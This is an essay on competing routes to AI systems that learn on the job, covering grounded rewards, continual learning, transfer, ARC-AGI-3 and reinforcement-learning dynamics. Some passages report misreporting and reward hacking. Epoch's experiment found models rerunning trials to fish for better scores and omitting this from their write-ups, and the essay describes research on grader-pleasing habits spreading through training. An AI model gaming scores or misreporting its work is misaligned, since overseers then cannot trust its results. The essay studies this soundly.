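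Here *r* is any reward that arrives along the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the founder puts her chance of a sale at 5 per cent, then raises it to 8 per cent after signing a large customer. If a sale is worth 1 and γ is 1, δ is 0 + 0.08 − 0.05, or 0.03. Because δ is positive, it reinforces whatever she did to win the customer, years before any money arrives.

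Silver and Sutton also want systems to act on the world instead of only exchanging text with a user. A scientific agent might read environmental sensors, operate a telescope or control a robot arm. In early 2025 their only examples were prototypes that operated a computer through its screen. Agents that run code and use ordinary software have since become common, so this part of their programme has advanced furthest.

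A system that acts can learn to predict what its actions will do, using what Silver and Sutton call a world model. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, an assistant would predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep. It would choose the better option and correct the model if later measurements differed from its predictions.

This comparison with reality matters because a model trained on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton also expect machines to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and acknowledge that this could make the machines harder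 to interpret.

### Rewards from consequences

A grounded reward measures the effects of an action. Silver and Sutton contrast it with "human prejudgement", in which someone scores an action before seeing its effects. The first three rows below follow their examples, and the last applies the idea to the wholesaler.

| Task | Prejudged reward | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | An expert's opinion of the advice | Resting heart rate, sleep and activity |
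| Language teaching | An expert's opinion of the lesson | The student's exam results |
| Baking | An expert's opinion of the recipe | Whether the person who ate the cake liked it |
| Checking invoices | A supervisor's opinion of the proposed payment | Disputes, late fees and overpayments found later |

A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, because different users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. A neural network takes in the user's conversation and the measured signals and produces a single number, the reward. The agent learns to maximise this number. Meanwhile the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network that calculates the reward. Their description amounts to

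$$\max_{w}\; U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r_w(x_t)\right]$$

where *x* stands for the signals and conversation at time *t*, *r* is the reward calculated with adjustable weights *w*, π with the subscript *w* is the behaviour that earns the most of that reward, and *U* is the user's satisfaction with the behaviour.

In their example the user asks the assistant to "improve my fitness", and the network combines heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the assistant is choosing between two plans, with invented effects:

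| Plan | Extra steps a day (thousands) | Fall in resting pulse (beats a minute) | Change in sleep (hours) | Reward with sleep weighted 1 | Reward with sleep weighted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening runs | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Lunchtime walks | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Steps and pulse have a weight of 1 throughout. At first the assistant recommends evening runs. After two weeks the user reports feeling exhausted, the weight on sleep rises from 1 to 4, and lunchtime walks now score higher than evening runs. The new weight applies to every later plan, so one complaint can guide months of learning from measurements collected automatically.

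Silver and Sutton also see this as a safeguard, since people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. They concede that it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The method works only if users notice and report what has gone wrong, and if the system can't raise their satisfaction without fixing the problem. A fitness assistant that flattered its user might score well on satisfaction without improving the user's health.

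### Workers who improve on the job

Patel (2025) reached a similar conclusion from everyday work. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast that would rewrite transcripts, choose clips and help with essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but the larger problem was that it did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, without anyone designing a separate exercise for each part of their job. He argued that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise.

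Patel compared prompting a model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel found that a model gave better suggestions after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries carried over to later sessions were also unreliable. The coding agent Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard to make with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

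Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought several of these problems had simple remedies. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save some and supply them at the start of every session. A programmer can write the reason for an improvement into the code. Mowshowitz also pointed out that people invest so much in training each other that many employees cost more than they earn for years, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into preparing one model for one job.

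This answer works well for tastes and rules that examples can convey. It is less convincing for learning the saxophone, where the student has to change in ways that nobody can write down. Mowshowitz replied that, with enough work, he could write a program to make a robot play the instrument. The robot would then produce the music without having learned anything from playing.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel that learning on the job is important but disagreed that reinforcement learning is the wrong kind of process for it. In a comment on Patel's essay, he suggested that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, and that a model could do the same. Models currently do this less well because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree.

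They also disagreed about timing. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work as easily and quickly as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AIs doing AI research to find the missing method. Greenblatt also thought that AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as people. He estimated the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. With that much computation, a machine that learned as well as a person from each operation would become vastly superhuman almost at once. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel cited the practice environments, which he later raised with Amodei, as evidence against an early date.

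### Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old

Sutskever told Patel that a developer taking this route would release something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who knows very little. After release, someone would tell it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial and error on the job.

Sutskever cites people as evidence that such a learner is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel, because she has her own sense of how well she is doing. Evolution may explain part of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those hardly existed for most of our evolution. To Sutskever, this suggests that people have a better general way of learning, not just useful inherited knowledge. This directly challenges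 Amodei's view that evolution gave people much of what models get from pretraining. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about the principle involved but couldn't discuss them.

The developer of such a system could combine what its copies learn in different jobs, which isn't possible with human workers. For example, one copy might spend a year in a hospital and another in an accounts office. Patel thinks the combined system might in effect become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. Sutton is more cautious, and told Patel that absorbing knowledge from elsewhere could corrupt a mind, because the new material could contain something like a virus or change the mind's goals.

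### Sutton's objections to language models

Sutskever and Patel both think language models lack something important. Sutton went further and argued to Patel that language models are the wrong place to start, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, they have no goal, because predicting text doesn't change the world. Ordinary conversation also gives them no ground truth, meaning nothing that settles which reply was right. If a user reacts unexpectedly, the model doesn't change.

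Patel replied that one can ask a model how a user is likely to react. A model solving a mathematics problem also often switches approach when its first one is failing. Sutton answered that neither of these involves learning from a surprise. He is right that the weights stay the same, but a model's predictions can still change. Garg and colleagues' network had fixed weights and still revised its predictions with each new example in the prompt, though it couldn't keep the revisions once the prompt was gone.

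Sutton's objection that language models lack goals is also weaker now. Patel pointed to models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, and Sutton granted that these have the goal of finding the proof. The same reasoning covers agents rewarded for completing software tasks. His objection therefore applies to pretraining alone, but not to the systems that companies now release.

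Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton saw no objection in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who begin with human knowledge become attached to it, so he expects language models to become another case of the bitter lesson.

By 2026 his position sounded milder. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that language was perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was over letting models learn afterwards. Most people on the other side would not object to this in principle, but they doubt that it is necessary or that anyone yet knows how to do it well.

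### People as teachers

Patel and Sutton disagreed just as sharply about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, prepare the bait and make the meat safe to eat, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. When he repeated the point to Sequoia, one of the investors replied that squirrels can't prove theorems, and that she would go to school to learn how to prove them.

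The idea that a learning machine needs teachers is as old as the field. Sutton likes to quote Alan Turing's wish for a machine that can learn from experience, but Turing gave the teacher a central role. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He proposed instead to build a machine with the mind of a child and educate it.

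Turing expected rewards and punishments to play a part in teaching, but he saw that they convey very little. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before getting it right. So he wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well. Suppose the wholesaler's fuel surcharge this week could be any of 64 percentages. A learner that tries one percentage at a time, and hears only "right" or "wrong", will need about 32 attempts on average, whereas a colleague can tell it the figure in one sentence.

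In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook, turned this idea into a research plan. A learner would begin in a simple simulated world with an artificial teacher, which would set tasks in language and give rewards. Later tasks would build on earlier ones, so the learner would need less practice for each new one. Real people could then teach it new tasks by talking to it.

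In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues described five levels of experience from which a machine could learn what words mean: small text collections, the text of the internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social interaction. As an example, they asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text might reveal that oranges and baseballs both roll, and pictures show their shapes. Someone who has handled all three also knows that an orange and a baseball feel similar in the hand, while an orange and a banana both have a peel and are good to eat. Later language models could explain all this from text alone, so Bisk and colleagues underestimated what a machine could learn from the text of the internet. Their case for social interaction is harder to dismiss, because people use language to get things done with other people, and a machine that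 never takes part can't find out whether its words had the intended effect.

Silver and Sutton count people as part of the environment an agent learns from. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are a large part of that experience. A user who reports that a cake tasted good or that a headache has gone is supplying a grounded reward. They object to scores that people give before anyone knows the result, because they say rewards based on such prejudgement impose a ceiling on what the agent can achieve.

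The two camps therefore disagree about what people are best able to provide. Turing and his successors have people supply the lessons, their order, and much of the meaning, while Silver and Sutton have people mainly report outcomes and let the system work out the rest. The wholesaler's clerk could do both. Telling the system this week's surcharge would save it weeks of trial and error. But if she insists on approving payments by a mistaken rule, a system rewarded for her approval will never improve on that rule.

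### What the route requires

A system that learns throughout use needs a lasting stream of experience, which is slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two physicists. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said a machine might learn to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer added that reinforcement learning works well when attempts are fast and almost free, as in Go, whereas physical experiments take time and money. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning belongs in areas where a system can learn from small mistakes to avoid big ones.

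Practising in a simulation avoids the danger, and the investors at Sequoia pointed out that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly this way. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and to correct them whenever real roads differed from them. Few employers could afford that for every job. He and Sutton would rather have the system learn its own simulator from experience, so that it could correct the simulator's errors itself.

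The reward has to remain a reliable measure of good work even when a capable system optimizes for it. If the wholesaler rewarded its system for having few disputes with suppliers, the system might learn to pay every invoice in full, since suppliers seldom complain about being overpaid. An audit would reveal the losses, but perhaps not for a year. Users' reactions arrive sooner, but experiments on learning from them have had mixed results.

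The system also needs somewhere to store what it learns. Silver and Sutton allow for either changing the weights or adapting in context, but in his interviews Sutton insists that the weights must change. Javed gave Sequoia the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. He wants machines to be able to adapt to the loss of something that basic.

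Some companies already update their models' weights after release. The company behind the coding tool Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and trains the model on all of it together. Javed objects that training on pooled data can't teach one user's copy something only that user wants, and he would prefer each copy to learn from its own stream of data. Doing that naively damages what the network has already learned, but Sutton thinks this problem can be solved.

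Someone must also allow the system to change. Developers test a model before release, but the results describe only the version they tested. Sutton told Sequoia that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by training it carefully and then freezing it, so a system that keeps learning needs some other way to stay reliable. Silver and Sutton accept that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. But they argue that a fixed system can become unsuitable when the world changes, while one that learns could detect that people were unhappy and adjust.

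### Who is building it

Several companies are now pursuing this route, and they differ most over how much their systems should take from people. Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund has also invested, and Google Cloud (2026) is providing computers for what the company calls a "superlearner".

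Ineffable's investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the superlearner will use no pretraining, imitation or human data. The plan Silver published with Sutton a year earlier was less radical. It aimed to combine the self-discovered knowledge of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, with the breadth that models get from human text. AlphaZero could start from nothing because a game has exact rules and a clear winner. Ineffable has to find a substitute for both for its system to learn about the wider world.

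Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, has published almost nothing about its methods. He told Patel in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion, which went further than it seemed because the company had no customers to serve. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company agreed to a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia that includes access to its new Vera Rubin computing platform. The company expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which also cites press reports of a $5 billion investment by Nvidia.

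A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. According to the Hebrew version, גלעד's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026), the product is meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. That would fit the plan Sutskever described to Patel.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab, which is much smaller and plans to hire only a few people at first. They want a network that learns how to keep learning at the same time as it acquires its first knowledge, and Javed doubts that anyone could add this ability to a finished model. Their long-term target is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that today's memory chips would use more than that just to store the weights. He also expects any new approach of this kind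 to perform worse than existing models at first, and he thinks companies with a product to protect can't risk going through that stage.

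## Does training on many tasks produce ability on new ones?

Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab assume that a general learner needs a new kind of training. OpenAI and Anthropic expect a model to become a general learner by practising enough different tasks. Their plan depends on transfer, which occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on others. If transfer is strong, a model that had practised thousands of other office jobs would need only a little guidance to check the wholesaler's invoices. It would need separate practice for every job if transfer is weak, and no developer could prepare for them all.

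### The argument from practice environments

Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers' spending showed how little their models' training transferred to new tasks. Suppliers were building environments in which models practised web browsing or financial modelling in Excel, yet people don't rehearse every program they might need. Patel wrote that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who saw a return to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies now pay experts to write out examples for a model to copy, much as they once paid them to turn their reasoning into rules.

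Patel saw the same problem in robotics. With little training, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Companies still have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry, because they lack a system that learns the way the human operator does.

Patel expected two replies. One was that developers need these skills only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way of learning. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. An AI researcher also wouldn't need to practise making PowerPoint slides. The other was that teaching a skill once, before release, is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but thought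 people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed what makes people useful. No laboratory would gain by building a training process for its own way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

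Two months later, Amodei replied to Patel that the environments are there to provide variety, and that skills learned on tasks a program can check already carry over to tasks it can't. Patel objected that people get good at both kinds of task, so Amodei's greater confidence about the checkable ones implied that models generalise less well than people do. Amodei conceded that this transfer might be incomplete.

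Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that varied practice creates a fast learner. If so, developers would be building many environments just before they succeeded, so their spending on them fits both views. A better test is to train a model on some kinds of task and try it on kinds it has never practised. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google did this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They sorted about 60 language datasets by kind of task, fine-tuned a model of 137 billion weights on all the kinds but one, and tested it on the one left out. Without examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Adding more kinds of training task generally helped, but in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, the same training worsened performance on new kinds of task.

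So many-task training can improve performance on new tasks, at least in a large enough model. But all these tasks were short text exercises, far more alike than processing invoices and doing laundry. Transfer can also fail between tasks that seem similar. Garg and colleagues' network could learn any linear function from a prompt, but it needed separate training before it could learn decision trees.

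### Two programming students

Sutskever used a comparison to explain to Patel why a model might do brilliantly on tests and disappoint at work. One student wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations. After that much preparation, a model's success in competitions is weak evidence that it will do other work well.

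He had in mind a failure in which a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a different one. When the user points this out, the model apologises again and brings back the original bug. A person who could win programming competitions would hardly ever do this.

Patel asked what the talented student had been doing before the 100 hours, since pretraining might be the model's equivalent. Sutskever answered that such people simply have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate, but this doesn't explain the ability. The comparison also depends on practice time being scarce, as it is for a person. A machine that could practice every occupation for 10,000 hours might not need the talent. It would still struggle with work that nobody can give it enough practice on, such as the northern depot's invoices.

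### What a child hears and what a model reads

The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many. At the same ratio of text to weights, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 13.5 trillion words, or 135,000 times as many. Reading wouldn't close the gap, since a 100,000-word novel every week for 50 years would add only 260 million words.

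The ratio is hard to interpret because a large model and a teenager don't end up with the same knowledge. The model knows far more facts, but Sutskever said that a 15-year-old somehow knows things more deeply and no longer makes the kinds of mistake that models make.

Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying about two megabytes a second. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as 30 trillion tokens of text. By this measure the child has had plenty of data, but much of it is repetitive. Sutskever remembers recognising cars well at five, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason.

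The BabyLM contests test how much a machine can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. In the main tracks, entrants may train on 100 million words or on 10 million, including transcribed speech and children's books. The best entries in 2023 used an improved version of BERT's design and scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text before hard text, but this mostly didn't help.

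These results show that learning grammar doesn't require a trillion words. They are weaker evidence about learning in general, because the tests covered little of the knowledge or problem-solving that people expect of current models. The early winners also went over the same text many times. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation tended to score higher, and in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the training text. A track that added pictures gives little support to LeCun's emphasis on vision, since none of its 2024 entries beat the organisers' baseline models.

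The 2025 contest added an interaction track, in which a small model could learn from a larger one acting as its teacher. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues had the small model write stories, which the teacher rated for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning with one million words of input improved storytelling as much as another 410 million words of ordinary next-word prediction. This fits Turing's view that a learner gains from having a teacher. But the teacher had itself learned from an enormous amount of text, so the method still relied on that text indirectly. That might not matter to a firm that already has a capable model, but it means the method doesn't fully explain how children learn from so few words, since their parents haven't read a trillion words.

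### Structure that a learner might start with

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman attributed much of the human advantage to the way people represent the world. They compared people with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, DQN played for 924 hours and reached less than a tenth of the score of a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions came close to the professional's score but still needed far more practice. People who had never played could match the professional within about 20 minutes if they first watched an expert for two minutes.

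Lake and colleagues were even more interested in what happens when the goal changes. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to lose as quickly as possible, or to beat a friend by the smallest margin, because they have a model of how the game works and can use it for any goal. DQN had learned which moves lead to a high score, so it would have to relearn the game almost from the beginning for each new goal.

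Lake and colleagues proposed that machines, like infants, should have certain foundations early in their learning. These include a basic grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, an ability to build new concepts from old ones, and a tendency to explain events by their causes. Their proposal would allow a machine to acquire these foundations through training, so it does not require the hand-built knowledge that Sutton warned against, although it sounds similar. They also left open whether evolution supplies the foundations in humans or infants learn them.

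LeCun agrees that a machine needs a model of the world, but wants it to learn that model mainly from video and other sensory data. Predicting every pixel wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves. In his design, an encoder *h* turns each part of the input into a list of numbers, and a predictor *g* estimates the list for a missing part *y* from the list for the visible part *x*. Training reduces

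$$\lVert g(h(x)) - h(y) \rVert^2$$

The error is measured on the lists the encoder produces rather than on pixels, so the encoder can leave out what is unpredictable. But the error would be zero if the encoder produced the same list for every input, so training has to include something that prevents this. After training, the system can use such predictions to choose between possible actions.

LeCun has long argued that scaling language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to build his own kind of system at a new company, AMI Labs. He also coauthored the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues that proposes judging AI by how fast it adapts. His design suits robotics, where text contains little of what a machine needs to know. The claim that language models can't acquire a usable model of an unfamiliar world has become much harder to defend, largely because of the ARC-AGI tests.

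### Games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised, in keeping with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

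On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026. Much smaller systems improved nearly as fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the yearly contest, whose entries must run offline, rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent within a year.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games and gives no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player must explore, build a model of the game, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Suppose a screen shows a blue square, a red bar and a grey door. Pressing "up" moves the square. Touching the bar turns a symbol in the corner, and the door opens only when the symbol points left. The player can discover all this only by acting and watching what changes. Later levels add new rules to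 the old ones.

The score compares the player's number of actions with the number people needed. At the test's release, ARC Prize squared that ratio, so a system that took twice as many actions as people earned a quarter of the credit for a level. This penalises a system that succeeds by trying everything. People can solve all the games, but the best models at the time of release scored under 1 per cent.

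| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The setup is the software that passes each screen to the model and each action back to the game. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official setup in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from the context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels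 with the new settings.

By September, the standard setup let a model keep notes it had chosen to save, while the adapted setup also preserved its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra still scored 37 points higher with the adapted setup. According to ARC Prize, that setup preserves the model's own work and doesn't give hints about the games, so Astra still had to discover the rules. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the higher score to the software, or "harness". A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because the adapted one suits OpenAI's models, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup.

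Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements in its own shorthand, then used them to plan. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of these notes, which recorded the direction of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and which control did what. In the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort for about $48,000, and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort for about $26,000. Maximum effort cost less because Astra needed fewer moves.

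This is close to what Lake and colleagues asked for, and it came from a model whose weights didn't change during play. It is the best evidence so far that broad training before release can produce a system that learns unfamiliar tasks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it impressive and felt vindicated by the symbolic notes, but he said it didn't prove AGI and expected the model to have trouble with open-ended work. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra soon reported faults in everyday use, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

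The test doesn't rule out Patel's side of the argument, for two reasons. First, OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much Astra practiced on similar games in training. The games in the test were new to it, but games of that kind may not have been, and under Chollet's formula that practice would count as experience. Second, each game has exact rules and responds immediately, so a wrong guess wastes only one move. By contrast, an underpaid supplier may not complain for a month, and may then give the wrong reason.

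### Inventing a training method

Research gives slower and noisier feedback than a game. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and a strong existing method to improve on.

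Fable 5 produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the extra time and excluding gains made outside the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, so that even a useless method would eventually get a good score by chance. The transcripts show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

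Knowing the SDPO method helped the models less than one might expect, because they struggled to carry it out and to judge noisy results. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original even when Epoch gave it the paper.

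The standard was severe, because SDPO is a success that human researchers chose to publish, and most researchers given the same computers and a few weeks would probably not match it either. Epoch also tested just one invention. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar in its own research contest. No run produced a fundamentally new method, although some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the relevant abilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure, so results from models released in mid-2026 may not hold for long.

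In mathematics, a proof checker rejects every bad argument, and models trained with such checks have proved famous theorems. But when the evidence was noisy and nobody was checking, models given the same kind of training seem to have carried over a habit of pursuing a high score.

### Which habits varied training favours

Epoch thinks the repeated runs were probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. If so, the training did transfer, but it transferred an unwanted habit. Several groups have begun to calculate which habits reinforcement learning should spread.

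*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics. How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it is at the start and how much better than the alternatives it scores. For the common method that compares several attempts at the same problem, the increase per batch of training is

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here θ measures how strongly the model favours the behaviour, π is the share of attempts that show it, and *Ā* is its average advantage, meaning how far those attempts score above their group's average. The constant κη depends on the training method.

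An invented example shows why variety matters. A trick that works on only one kind of task appears in 10 per cent of attempts at tasks of that kind. A general habit that works on every kind appears in 1 per cent of all attempts. Both have an advantage of 1, κη is 1, and there are 1,000 batches of training. For simplicity, these shares stay fixed during training.

| Training | Total push towards the trick | Total push towards the general habit |
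|---|---|---|
| 1,000 batches of one kind of task | 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
| 10 batches of each of 100 kinds | 10 × 0.10 = 1 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |

With one kind of task, training strongly favors a trick that works only on that task over the general habit. With a hundred kinds, each trick gets only ten batches of practice, while every batch reinforces the general habit. In real training the shares change along the way, so whichever is ahead gains faster than in this example.

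*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more complete account called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers checked it against real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

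This gives a mechanism for what Amodei expects. Exploring before acting, checking one's work and keeping track of what has failed help on almost any task, so varied practice should strengthen them more than tricks for particular programs. But working out what the grader rewards and supplying it also helps on almost any task. Using a simpler mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety in training can make such reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at first.

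The evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported that versions of o3 from later in its reinforcement learning more often did what their grader would reward when that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a student project on one model with its own training history, so it suggests that the effect isn't universal but doesn't show how common it is.

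A model that had learned to investigate would ring the wholesaler's haulier about a strange surcharge. One that had learned to satisfy its grader might approve all payments under 500 euros without checking them, because the manager never questions those. Both would score well in the first month, so the wholesaler could find it hard to tell them apart at first.

### Many services instead of one learner

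Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether AI needs a single general learner. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that people use "intelligence" for two abilities that occur together in humans. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Chollet's definition separates these abilities, and engineers can do the same in machines. One process develops a system, which then does a limited job without having to learn anything.

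Drexler expected AI to automate the work of AI development step by step, including collecting data, choosing a design, training and testing. Developing new services would then be a service too. The collection of services could eventually provide any service people wanted, including new ones, and in that sense would be general. No single part would be a general agent with its own goals. He considered this path more realistic and safer than building one all-purpose mind.

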